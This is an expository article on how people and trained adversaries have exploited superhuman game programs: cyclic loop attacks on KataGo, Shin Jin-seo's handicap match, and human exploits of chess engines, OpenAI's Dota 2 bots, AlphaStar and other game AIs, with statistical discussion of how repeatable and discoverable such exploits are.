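The continuous adversary builds nearly the same group inside the loop every time, with an arrangement that the team calls a double cut. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attack is narrower because KataGo's training on loops had left fewer weaknesses to exploit. Pelrine found this attack the hardest to reproduce. He won in May 2024, playing Black against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

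His early corner moves encouraged KataGo to play along the sides, which left him room to build the inner group. At move 27 he made an odd-looking move to draw one reply immediately and another at move 36. By move 47 he had outlined the inner group.

From move 59, Pelrine steered KataGo into making an eye for its future loop, which it completed at move 108. Players normally try to stop their opponents from making eyes, but he had seen such eyes help earlier attacks. This fits Wu's suggestion that the network miscounts eyes around a loop.

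Pelrine also isolated a tail of white stones that would extend from the loop. KataGo nearly closed the loop at move 232, and by move 249 Pelrine had played the moves to surround it. He then played waiting moves until KataGo attacked the inner group at move 260, which let him complete the double cut six moves later.

Pelrine had got this far in several failed attempts, but KataGo had defended in time. This time he made the final threat look like an ordinary capture. He first played two moves to make sure his own stones had enough liberties. He then played move 277, which threatened to cut off the tail and also filled liberties of the loop. If KataGo had connected the tail, it would have lost the entire loop. It played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail at move 279.

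KataGo was still well ahead if the loop survived, and it could have saved the loop by capturing part of the inner group. Instead, it played elsewhere again at move 280. Pelrine then filled another liberty. KataGo could no longer capture the inner group in time and soon resigned.

Capturing the tail was worth so many points that Black would have wanted to do it even without a plan to capture the loop. The team thinks this made KataGo less likely to search the moves that led to the loop's capture. KataGo made the same critical mistake when they gave it 4,096 visits, so the trap might work against a deeper search than the one Pelrine faced. But they checked only one position, and the result does not show that the disguise caused the mistake.

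The continuous adversary does not seem to use this disguise, yet it often wins at settings where Pelrine has not won with its method. Tseng and colleagues suggest that it may exploit blind spots it finds by querying KataGo's network, or that its strategy may have another component they have not recognised. Pelrine therefore understood the attack well enough to copy most of it, and he used an idea of his own for the rest.

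### The larger loop and the transformer game

The big cyclic attack was much easier for Pelrine. In July 2024, after two failures, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. He aimed for a large loop with an eye and for plenty of liberties on his surrounding groups, although the adversary's games show that the eye is unnecessary. The inner group had to be big, but not so big that KataGo could invade it or connect the loop to its other groups.

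KataGo had outlined the loop by move 106, and Pelrine had walled it off by move 191. At move 232, KataGo could still have attacked his group in the top left. That would have led to a seki between this group and the loop, giving KataGo enough time to capture another of the surrounding groups. It didn't attack, and Pelrine captured the loop at move 253.

He chose the older network so that he could compare the attacks, and it was not an easy target for this method. The big adversary won 35 per cent of its games against the older network at 65,536 visits, compared with 56 per cent against the newer one, which it had trained against.

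The difference between three attempts and more than 20 is not conclusive evidence that the big attack works better. If both attacks gave Pelrine the same chance per game, and "more than 20" means 21, a split at least this favourable to the big attack would occur about 13 per cent of the time. He also tried the big attack after many games against the same network, so practice may have helped. However, he won with it at eight times as many visits, which strengthens the case for the big attack. A bigger loop is also a simple goal for a human player, while the continuous attack requires a precise shape and something else that the team may not have identified.

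Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of these opponents to beat. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on that program, describes how he built a square inner group by move 56, modelled on some of the original adversary's wins. He then surrounded the program's loop, giving his outer groups many liberties. The program could not save the loop after move 208 and resigned at move 244. It had never practised on loops, so his success fits the idea that KataGo's practice makes the attack harder for people but does not prevent it.

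A human would not find it hard to defend the positions these attacks rely on. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur who took over the victim's moves at the right moment would save the game almost every time. The amateur could stop a cyclic attack by capturing the inner group, and the gift attack by not offering the stones.

### KataGo's resistance in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, but the team did not test them because it would have had to adapt its attack software. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in 2025, covers the same networks, so it does not show how well KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 resist trained adversaries or people.

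The earlier results give some reason to expect that weaknesses remain. Training loop attacks against the networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 took about 1,155, 1,098 and 293 extra GPU-days respectively, and the attacks' win rates at 4,096 visits were 47, 65 and 75 per cent. New attacks should have become harder to find if KataGo had been running out of weaknesses. The comparison is rough, because the training methods changed and the team thinks the continuous adversary got stuck with an unusually narrow attack.

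The larger networks might do better, since they have more of the capacity that Wu thinks is needed to count correctly around a loop. Continued training on loops would also help against known variations. But earlier increases in size and training did not remove the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues do not report a measured win rate for a person against any of the retrained networks. KataGo's networks are free to download, so a strong amateur could measure one by choosing a recent network and a fixed search setting, announcing the number of games in advance, and publishing every result.

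## What Go players discovered without a machine

Every attack that Pelrine copied came from a trained adversary, so his games do not show whether Go players would have found one by themselves. The history of play against strong programs offers some evidence. People knew of several weaknesses before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo, and professionals have occasionally beaten very strong programs. According to Wu, a year or more before the cyclic adversary existed, people had also noticed that programs misjudge loops.

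### Weaknesses that people already knew

Wang and colleagues list the older weaknesses of Go programs, drawing largely on discussions with Wu. They consider the cyclic weakness unusual because it affects the best programs even when they search very deeply, lets a player win consistently, and does not require exact moves or positions. None of the older weaknesses has all of these properties.

The best-known discovery involves ladders, often the first tactic a beginner learns. One player chases a few of the opponent's stones diagonally across the board. At each step, the defender has only one move that might escape, and the attacker has only one move that keeps up the threat. The fleeing stones die if they hit the edge or one of the attacker's stones, and get away if they reach friendly stones. A failed ladder usually leaves the attacker's stones badly exposed, so misjudging one can decide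 the game.

People can follow a ladder by eye because each move has few sensible alternatives. Programs trained by self-play had trouble with ladders because the outcome can depend on a stone across the board, dozens of moves away. They still made mistakes with thousands of playouts per move. No one in particular is credited with finding this weakness, since any player who knows the tactic can see when a program is playing out a hopeless ladder.

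Some players may have deliberately exploited Leela Zero's weakness in ladders. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, the forum thread where players discussed the adversary in late 2022, one participant mentioned "specialists" who could force Leela Zero into ladders. The post gives no names or results. If the post is accurate, people had found a weakness in a strong program and learned how to trigger it, though not necessarily how to win regularly.

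Wu largely fixed this problem in KataGo with a hand-written algorithm that reads basic ladders and passes the results to the network. He later added broken ladders from professional games to KataGo's training data.

Another, less predictable weakness involved liberties. Programs occasionally failed to detect that they or their opponent could capture a very large group on the next move, in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. Wang and colleagues describe no consistent pattern behind these failures, so a player who benefited from one would not know how to cause another. KataGo now receives liberty counts as input, which reduces the problem. In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, a forum discussion of a classic Go problem, Spight attributed programs' relative weakness in capturing races to their inability to count as humans do.

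Players did not have to discover mirror Go, because they had long used it against each other. Programs do not normally train against it, but over a long game they have many chances to play a good move that also breaks the symmetry, so mirror Go wins only occasionally. Wang and colleagues mention no special countermeasure.

Michael Dennis's position is different because he built it by hand to expose a blind spot. When KataGo plays it against itself, Black loses 40 per cent of the time. The team compares the position with a standard exercise in which a learning program must walk along the edge of a cliff without a misstep. Even a low error rate adds up in such a task. If White challenged Black ten times and Black answered correctly 95 per cent of the time, Black would get through all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. Nobody could use the position in an ordinary game, and the team reports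 no fix.

The remaining item on the list is an opening pattern called Mi Yuting's flying dagger, after a Chinese professional. Some of its variations require unusual moves, and a player who misses one falls behind. The list does not identify who first noticed that programs played it badly. Wu added a large collection of variations to KataGo's training, but *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* reports that only the larger networks were trained on them. Even with an advantage from the pattern, few people can stay ahead of a superhuman program for the rest of the game.

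Tony Wang, commenting under the explainer that first appeared as *Go has been un-solved*, said that countermeasures had made ladders and the flying dagger useless for consistently beating top programs like KataGo. Wu usually takes his extra training positions from professional games in which a human found a better move than KataGo's analysis did. The weaknesses that people notice therefore tend to disappear, and a count of those that remain at any time understates the number people have found.

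### Single wins by professionals

Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game of his 2016 match against AlphaGo, DeepMind's first superhuman Go program, is probably the most famous human victory over a Go program. AlphaGo replied badly after Lee wedged a stone into the centre at move 78. But Lee lost game 5, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1, according to The Korea Times. With one win in five games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for his true win rate runs from 0.5 to 72 per cent.

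DeepMind never released that version of AlphaGo, so other players could not test whether the same idea would work again. Lee showed that a person could, during a game, find a move that a very strong program mishandled, but his win gives no evidence of a repeatable method.

Ryan Li's win over the transformer program is easier to explain. *Vision transformer* describes how Li, a 4 dan professional playing Black, started the flying dagger between moves 8 and 12. The program made several small errors, then a larger one at move 34, when it should have captured a single stone. By move 61 Li had a considerable advantage. The program later tried to live inside his territory at the top, failed, and resigned after 209 moves.

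Li then agreed to avoid the pattern in a rematch. The program gave him a chance to start it at move 11, but he chose a simpler continuation. Li was level or slightly ahead for most of the game, but the program overtook him late and won by 4 points. It also beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan professional, by 12 points.

Two games are too few to show how much the flying dagger helped Li, especially as the program was only about as strong as a top professional at this setting. Still, the move-by-move commentary traces his lead to the pattern. The team had trained the program without KataGo's prepared positions, and Li apparently benefited from a known weakness that Wu had already removed from KataGo.

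### Shin Jin-seo's match with two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a televised match in Seoul. He received two handicap stones in each game, a head start worth about 18 points. Son, who reported on the first game, writes that Shin chose two stones because he thought that humans could not beat AI on even terms and that three stones would give him the advantage. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead until the end.

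Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo can reportedly consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move. If "variations" means visits, that is about 200 times as many as Latest needs to be superhuman.

Shin said he prepared for a month, while The Korea Times reports that he studied KataGo for months. In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo's second move approached his corner stone from three spaces away. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo a point, but it kept him from playing as he had prepared. A fight on the lower side went badly for him. When he tried to split White's groups at move 103, the estimated chances of winning turned in KataGo's favour for the first time. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right, and Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind by the program's estimate.

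Two days later KataGo opened with a long standard sequence. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. At move 102 he abandoned his plan to avoid fighting, cut White's large central group in two, and went on to win by 4.5 points. In the third game, on 21 July, he concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never dropped below 95 per cent. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

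In his two wins, Shin started about 18 points ahead and finished 4.5 and 11.5 points ahead, so KataGo gained roughly 14 and 7 points on him. He told reporters that he could not confidently say he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones. With two wins in three games, the 95 per cent interval for his win rate runs from 9 to 99 per cent, which supports his caution.

None of the three newspaper reports mentions Shin trying the cyclic attack or any other known exploit. They don't mention a rule against exploits either, so it is unclear whether he could have tried one. The play they describe looks like strong ordinary Go. Shin would have had a practical reason to avoid the cyclic attack, because KataGo had been trained against loops for more than three years and a failed attempt could have lost him his head start.

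He did name one weakness, that KataGo was "too perfect" because it didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind. This helps an opponent who starts with a lead, but it gives a player who starts without one no way to catch up.

Pelrine, an amateur, beat a KataGo bot in 2023 after giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin, a far stronger player, received a two-stone head start. They played different versions of KataGo, so the comparison is not exact, but the weaker player won from a position eleven stones worse. An exploit can explain this in a way that playing strength cannot, because the bot's large opening lead did not help it detect the danger to its loop of stones.

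### People had noticed the loops before 2022

Players had used KataGo since 2019 and other strong programs for longer, but no one is known to have beaten any of them repeatedly with a loop before the adversary appeared. This suggests that people were unlikely to find the attack unaided. The strength of this evidence depends on whether players had really overlooked the weakness, how many were looking for one, and how often ordinary play would have revealed it.

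They had not completely overlooked the weakness. In February 2023, in the thread RobertJasiek started about Pelrine's wins, Wu wrote that it "was first found, in like 2020 or 2021". He tested Leela Zero and other programs around that time.

Wu made a similar point in an earlier post, which the forum user luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. He said that programs had turned out a few years before to misjudge "two-headed dragons", just as they misjudge ladders. In Wu's view, the adversary was new because someone had automated a program to play for these positions.

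A two-headed dragon is a looped group that lives even though both its eyes look false. An eye is false if the opponent can force its owner to fill it to keep the surrounding stones connected. By a common rule of thumb, an eye in the middle of the board is false when the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a two-headed dragon, the stones around each eye also connect the long way round the loop, so the owner never has to fill either eye.

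Go players already had a name for a loop that breaks the usual rules. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that the shape can also fool people at first, but that they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

Wu gives approximate dates from memory and does not say who noticed the problem or how. In the interview, he credits the researchers with finding the weakness. Both accounts can be true if people already knew that programs misjudged such groups, and the researchers discovered that an opponent could regularly create and exploit them. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction and add that nobody had known the weakness could be exploited consistently.

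Whoever first noticed the problem may have spotted it in a program's evaluation of a finished position. That is algorithmic help, but anyone with a copy of KataGo could easily get it.

People found the misjudgement within about two years of KataGo's release, but none of them is known to have turned it into a way of winning during the next year or two. This could be because that step was hard, or because the few people who knew of the problem wanted to improve the program rather than beat it and saw little reason to worry about positions that rarely arose.

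### How much the silence can prove

Players would rarely have discovered the attack through ordinary play. Wu estimates that large loops that are not already safe occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so someone who had played KataGo 500 times would have had at most about a 39 per cent chance of seeing one. Wu adds that many of these groups turn out to be alive anyway, so the program's error does no visible harm. A player who did capture such a group might easily put it down to luck.

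Players were interested in programs' mistakes. In August 2021, a forum user with a British 2 dan rank wrote in *a rare katago l&d issue* that AI bugs were getting rarer, and posted a KataGo self-play game in which Black missed a chance to kill a large white group. But collecting mistakes is different from looking for a way to beat the program. It is also hard to be sure that a move is a mistake. In *AI misses move of the year*, a thread about a professional's move that AI had reportedly missed, John Fairbairn wondered how anyone could know that the program had not found the move as early as the professional did. Players who get used to trusting a stronger program may doubt their own judgement before they doubt the program's moves.

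A simple calculation shows why the number of deliberate attempts matters. Suppose each serious attempt to find a repeatable exploit has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. The probability that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with no successes:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

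Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate unless $n$ is small.

| Independent attempts without success | Upper bound on the chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Nobody knows which row applies, because nobody counted how many KataGo users were trying to break it. If a serious attempt is a strong player testing one idea for a week, one person would need about 19 years to make a thousand attempts. There is no known organised human effort on that scale.

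The attempts would not be independent either, because Go players learn from similar books and teachers and share ideas about what programs do badly. Twenty people trying mirror Go reveal little more about the remaining weaknesses than one person trying it. If a thousand attempts covered only 50 different ideas, they would amount to 50 tests, and the bound would be about 6 per cent per idea.

Even the bound for a thousand attempts does not rule out success. If the true chance were 0.3 per cent, another thousand independent attempts would produce at least one success with 95 per cent probability. A large, organised search could therefore find an attack that any particular player would be very unlikely to think of.

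A deliberate search could plausibly have found this one. The misjudgement was known, Go players had the concept of a looped group, and a strong program will often close the loop itself because that is a good move. An attacker who suspected loops could also have set up a few on a board and checked KataGo's evaluation before trying to reach one in a game.

Finding the attack without a machine was harder than it looks in hindsight. RobertJasiek suggested trying everything out of the ordinary to find gaps in a program's understanding, including unusual rules, "topologies", ko fights and capturing races. Loops count as topologies, but he made the list after the attack was public. A player in 2021 would have had to choose loops from many possibilities and keep trying after early failures, without knowing that the idea could work.

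Casual players were thus very unlikely to stumble on a reliable cyclic attack. The lack of reported discoveries is much weaker evidence about what a group of strong players would have found if they had spent several months looking. Given what Wu already knew by 2021, an informed guess is that they would have found at least a crude version, but nobody ran that experiment. It can no longer be run for cyclic attacks, because every serious player who might take part has probably heard of them.

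### Finding an attack and passing it on

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, but Gleave and colleagues describe its strategy as simple enough to teach to a person, who can then beat the programs unaided.

This could happen quickly. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, players studied the adversary's games during the discussion. One participant posted a short series of diagrams and advised surrounding KataGo's circular group from both inside and outside, but admitted that this didn't explain how to get the program to build the circle. Another player captured a huge group but still lost because he was too far behind elsewhere on the board.

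Then another player reported beating a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts per move, under Japanese rules with 6.5 points of komi. This appears to be the win by a 5 kyu that gennan later mentioned. Fifty playouts is below the 128 visits at which Latest becomes superhuman. The report came before KataGo's developers added loops to its training in mid-December 2022, so the human win came within weeks of forum members seeing the adversary's games.

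These players worked out much of the attack themselves, but they already knew that it relied on loops, so they didn't have to test the ideas that would not have worked. Their success is good evidence that people could learn the attack easily, but very weak evidence that it was easy to find.

If finding an attack costs $F$ and each new user spends $c$ on learning it, then $n$ users spend $F + nc$ in total, or

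$$c + \frac{F}{n}$$

each. As the attack spreads, the cost of discovery matters less and less. Divided among a thousand users, the adversary's entire training would come to about 2.2 GPU-days per person. A discovery that only one well-equipped team can afford may therefore still put an attack in the hands of many people, provided that it is simple enough for them to learn.

The programs learned to defend more slowly. In the thread on Pelrine's wins, Wu explained that KataGo had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. The network still had to learn from those positions that earlier ones were dangerous, which he expected to take several more versions. Meanwhile, an attacker could stay ahead by making the capture inevitable further in advance. On the OGS forum, players following the training saw the network's probability for the correct move in one position rise from 2 to 7.8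 per cent over three successive versions.

Even a complete fix would have helped only people who installed it. One player in the OGS thread was still using a small KataGo network from February 2020, which he considered strong enough to review his games. Wu noted that networks of that size came before any training on blind spots.

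## Human exploits of strong programs in other games

Nobody can now test whether Go players would have found the cyclic attack unaided, but people have beaten strong programs in other games without help from a trained adversary. The best-known cases are in chess and the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Relevant questions about each case are whether the program was superhuman at the time, who found the exploit and with what help, whether it can be described in a sentence or two, and whether it kept working.

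### Chess: locking the position

Chess engines of the 2000s evaluated positions with handwritten rules that gave heavy weight to material, counting a rook as about five pawns and a bishop or knight as about three. These values assume that the pieces can move freely. If the pawns block each other across the whole board, a rook has no open line and may be worth less than a knight. A player who is behind on material can then sometimes build a fortress, a position that the opponent cannot break into. A fortress leads to a draw under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

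In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura used these facts to beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in a game with three minutes per player. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, describes the game, which went roughly like this:

1. Rybka opened with the Grob, a weak first move. Nakamura did not try to punish it, and let Rybka gain space until the pawns had locked.
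2. He gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was now well ahead on material but had no way through.
3. He waited while the game moved towards a draw under the fifty-move rule.
4. Rybka advanced a pawn to avoid the draw, which was already a serious mistake.
5. Rybka was very short of time and missed a chance to build a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops as a joke, and gave checkmate on move 271.

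Limited search depth explains the fourth step. Suppose an engine looks 20 turns ahead. The fifty-move rule covers 100 turns, so the search reaches the draw only when each side has about ten moves left. Until then, every sequence it examines ends with the engine ahead on material, so the engine keeps playing as before. Once the search reaches the draw, each waiting move scores as a draw, while a pawn move restarts the count and preserves the apparent advantage. The engine therefore pushes the pawn, even if this opens lines for its opponent. Programmers call this kind of failure the horizon effect, and michechess89 mentions it when discussing this game in *Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)*.

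Players found the method by trial and error. Copeland watched many such games live on the Internet Chess Club server, though he warns that his memory is slightly shaky. He recalls masters first getting draws by closing the position, then finding ways to win because the engine repeated its strategic errors from game to game. A blog post from the time, *More on computers and humans* (2008), supports part of this, quoting a reader who had seen Nakamura repeatedly sacrifice material for a blockade and draw, even when he was a piece or two behind. The computer had a server rating of 3600 and Nakamura 3300. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts that he would score about 15 per cent, so every draw raised his rating.

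Rybka was very probably superhuman. In September 2008 a user commenting on the Chessgames page *Rybka (Computer)* mocked its rating of 3200 because Vadim Milov, a grandmaster rated 2705, had drawn a game with it on normal terms. One draw is no evidence against the rating, because a player rated 495 points lower should still score about 5.5 per cent, or one draw in about nine games. Engines also have a larger advantage in three-minute games, because people lose more accuracy than engines do when they have to hurry. Nakamura had to play 271 moves in three minutes, an average of two-thirds of a second each.

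The short time limit also hurt Rybka, which might have found its fortress with more time. Draws by blockade seem to have been repeatable, but this game is the only well-documented win. Players also could not always lock the position. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster playing the engine Stockfish with Rybka's help writes that Stockfish's only weakness may be its failure to recognise that locked positions can be unwinnable. He hoped to exploit this by setting up a fortress, but he was already struggling by then and could not reach the right position.

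### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot of 2017

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base. Every player controls a hero, and waves of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes towards the enemy base. Towers guard the lanes, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the opposing base. A one-on-one version uses a single lane, and a player wins it by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

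OpenAI trained a bot for one-on-one Dota 2 mainly through self-play. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), successive versions beat the professional Arteezy 10–0, the top one-on-one player Sumail 6–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0 within three days in August. Sumail called the bot unbeatable.

Two days before the Arteezy match, the professional Pajkatt had won one of his three games. He bought a magic wand, an item that stores healing, much earlier than usual. He then lured the bot into a fight that it would normally have won, and healed himself with the wand and other items. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI drew the sets of items used in training from a list of a few dozen, so it added Pajkatt's set to the list.

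OpenAI then let visitors to The International, the game's world championship, try to beat the bot "by any means possible". The visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

The first requires very little fighting. The player walks behind the bot's outer towers to where its creeps appear, gets them to chase, and leads them away. The player repeats this with each new wave until dozens of creeps are following. Few creeps are left to defend the lane, so the player's own creeps eventually destroy the bot's tower.

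The second exploit uses two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, which make the player's hero much faster than the bot's at the start. This allows a quick first kill, after which the player needs only one more. In the third, the player kills the bot at the lowest level by quickly landing three to five "razes", spells that strike at a set distance from the hero. OpenAI says this took a lot of skill but that several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it.

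OpenAI does not mention any program helping these players, and each exploit can be described in a sentence or two. The creep and item exploits fit OpenAI's explanation that the bot becomes confused in situations very different from its training. The raze attack depends more on accuracy, so it is closer to outplaying the bot.

The bot was probably superhuman in ordinary one-on-one play. If Arteezy, Sumail and Dendi had played independent games against a single version, losing all 18 would put their chance of winning a game below about 15 per cent. But OpenAI kept changing the bot, and Sumail won two of three games against the previous day's version. OpenAI also doesn't say which version the visitors faced or how many games they won.

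Players rated 6,000 to 7,000 beat the bot, while Arteezy, rated about 10,000, lost ten games in a row. This looks like the non-transitive cycle that marks an exploit, although the ratings mostly reflect the five-player game. OpenAI expected to fix all three exploits by adding them to training, as it had with the early wand, and then moved on to the five-player game. If the exploits stopped working, that would therefore be better evidence of how easily a developer can patch a known gap than of how the bot would have handled the next one.

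### OpenAI Five and the team that won ten games

OpenAI's program for the full game, OpenAI Five, controlled all five heroes of a team. OpenAI (2018) reports that an early version won two games against strong players in August 2018 but lost a third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. Later that month, it lost at The International. After more training, it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019.

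OG had tried to exploit OpenAI Five's suspected trouble with early ambushes and randomness by building an unusual line-up, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. One player chose Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, and another killed the program's creeps before they could join the fighting. OG kept the first game close early on, but the program consistently won the larger battles.

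Five days later, OpenAI opened the program to the public for just over three days. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Its win rate of 99.4 per cent includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some of them before the fighting had begun. Without those, it lost 42 of 4,117 games, or 1 per cent.

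One team won ten games in a row. Only 32 wins are left for the other 28 successful teams, so at most four of those teams can have won more than once. ONE Esports describes the method of the team with ten wins:

1. The players spread out to attack buildings in different lanes and avoided large battles.
2. They killed the program's creeps before these reached their base. Dota makes buildings much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program's heroes could not easily break in.
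3. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack a building and get away.
4. They bought items that increase damage to buildings. Once the Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the program came back to defend.

Some of these ideas had already failed for OG, perhaps because OG ended up in the large battles that the program usually won, while the other team avoided them. Neither account is detailed enough to confirm this, and OG played only two games.

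The program had probably faced few opponents like this. It played 80 per cent of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions, and Berner and colleagues say that it relied heavily on large group battles. When both sides seek such battles, neither gets much practice against a team that avoids them.

Hand-written parts of the program may have made invisibility harder for it to deal with. Players normally reveal invisible heroes with items such as certain wards. A script decided when the program bought wards, according to nadipity, an OpenAI team member answering questions on Reddit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that training would not change, but thought that the program could learn to handle invisibility.

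Whether the program was superhuman depends on whether the claim is about the full game or the restricted version it played, which had only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out several items. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on the fairness of such contests, lists further objections, including that the program's heroes timed and coordinated their abilities in ways that seem impossible for people. In the restricted game, the program was at least as good as any human team that had faced it. But this claim depends partly on its results against the public, because it played only two games against OG, and winning both is compatible with a true win rate as low as 16 per cent.

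Nobody knows how long the exploit would have lasted. OpenAI closed public access after the weekend and had no plans to reopen it.

### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar won its first ten games against two professionals, five against TLO and five against MaNa. In January 2019 MaNa played one more game on a live stream and won.

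AlphaStar receives a list of units and their properties instead of an image of the screen (DeepMind, 2019). Earlier versions got this information for the whole visible map at once, but the new version he faced had to move a camera around, as people do.

MaNa loaded a few Immortals, heavy ground units, into a flying transport and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar's army turned back to defend, MaNa picked up his units before it arrived, waited for it to leave, and returned. This kept AlphaStar from attacking while MaNa built more Immortals, which are strong against the Stalkers that made up most of AlphaStar's army. MaNa eventually won with his Immortals.

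A human player would probably have left a few defenders at home or built something to shoot down the transport. AlphaStar reacted to each visit as if it were the first. The restricted camera doesn't fully explain this. Vinyals, one of its developers, said the program still received a list of what it had built, and its memory kept track of earlier actions and camera positions. But its network did not change during a match, so it could adjust only in ways it had already learned. It seems to have had little practice against an opponent who kept threatening its base and leaving.

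Jeffrey reports in *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* that MaNa found a weakness in the new version of AlphaStar. MaNa exploited it several times in one game, but nobody repeated this in a second game, so the evidence for a repeatable exploit is weak. AlphaStar was also not clearly superhuman. MaNa was a strong professional but not the best in the world, and the version that had to use a camera lost its only public game.

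In October 2019, DeepMind described training AlphaStar against "exploiter" agents, which were trained to expose the main agent's flaws instead of winning against everyone (DeepMind, 2019). These agents search for the same kind of weakness that MaNa found by hand.

### Diplomacy, Pokémon and Generals.io

Planned tests and complete records can show how often people fail to find an exploit. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes one such test, in a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation. Seven players command the powers of Europe before the First World War. The researchers invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in three programs. Each program was tested in 35 games, and in each game one of the two players faced six copies of it.

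Seven equally strong players would each average 14.3 per cent of the points. The experts scored 39.1 per cent against DipNet, an older program, and 22.5 per cent against the researchers' own network without search. Against the same network with search, they scored only 5.7 per cent. They faced the programs in that order, so practice should have helped them most against the last one. Search therefore seems to have removed whatever weaknesses they had been exploiting, unlike in Go, where it only slowly reduces the danger of the cyclic attack. But 35 games gave the two experts little time to find weaknesses, and none of these programs was superhuman.

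A fixed program can lose its advantage as people get to know it. *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports that a Pokémon program won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Its testers found that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. A program trained to exploit it won about 100 per cent of the time. The Pokémon program was clearly not superhuman, however, and the paper does not describe how the human players adapted in a way that others could copy.

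The best recent test of a superhuman program comes from Generals.io, an online game in which players expand their armies across a grid while most of the map is hidden. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that played on the public one-on-one ladder for two months with a fixed network. The program came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games.

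The two highest-rated human players had many games in which to study the program. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, won 67 of 256, and shimatetsu won 18 of 50. Straka and colleagues do not report a repeatable exploit.

Win totals alone cannot rule out a simple exploit. Mithraaaa would have the same total, 67 wins in 256 games, if he had won 22 of his first 206 games and then found a method that won 45 of the last 50. The replays are public, so anyone could check whether his results improved. A simple exploit that spread through the community should have helped weaker players, but those rated below 80 won only 40 of their 346 games (about 12 per cent).

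Straka and colleagues suggest one reason the program might be hard to exploit. They deployed an average of its network over roughly the last thousand training steps, and they think this average may retain responses to strategies that the latest network no longer encounters in self-play. The average beat the latest network in their tests, but they did not train an adversary or ask people to look for exploits, so they have not tested whether averaging makes the program harder to exploit.

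### What public access added

OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public to find its weaknesses. It already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot, but wrote that it did not know how far this was true of the new program. A two-game match against professionals could not settle this, because a weakness that makes a program lose 1 per cent of its games has only about a 2 per cent chance of appearing in two games. The first human win over OpenAI Five came after 459 public games, just over six hours after the start, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

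Public access also let players build on each other's attempts. They discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service, while the program stayed the same. Packt Hub quotes one player as saying "the bots are locked, they are not learning, but we humans are." Chess players on the Internet Chess Club had a similar advantage, because Rybka repeated its errors and spectators could watch others exploit them.

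MaNa's discovery could not spread the way attacks on KataGo can, because the public could not play the version of AlphaStar he beat. The strategy that won ten games against OpenAI Five could not spread that way either once that program went offline. KataGo is free to download, so anyone who reads about a new attack can try it on the same network that lost to it.

Letting many people play against a program does not guarantee that they will find an exploit. Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploits that work against hand-written game bots, even with "the entire Internet trying to break it". The results partly support him. GamesBeat reports that the winning players had an average rating of 6,500, far above an ordinary player's, and that teams with at least one win won only 24 per cent of their games. Their 42 wins came from about 175 games. But the experiment lasted just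 over three days, so players had little time to develop and share a strategy that takes practice.

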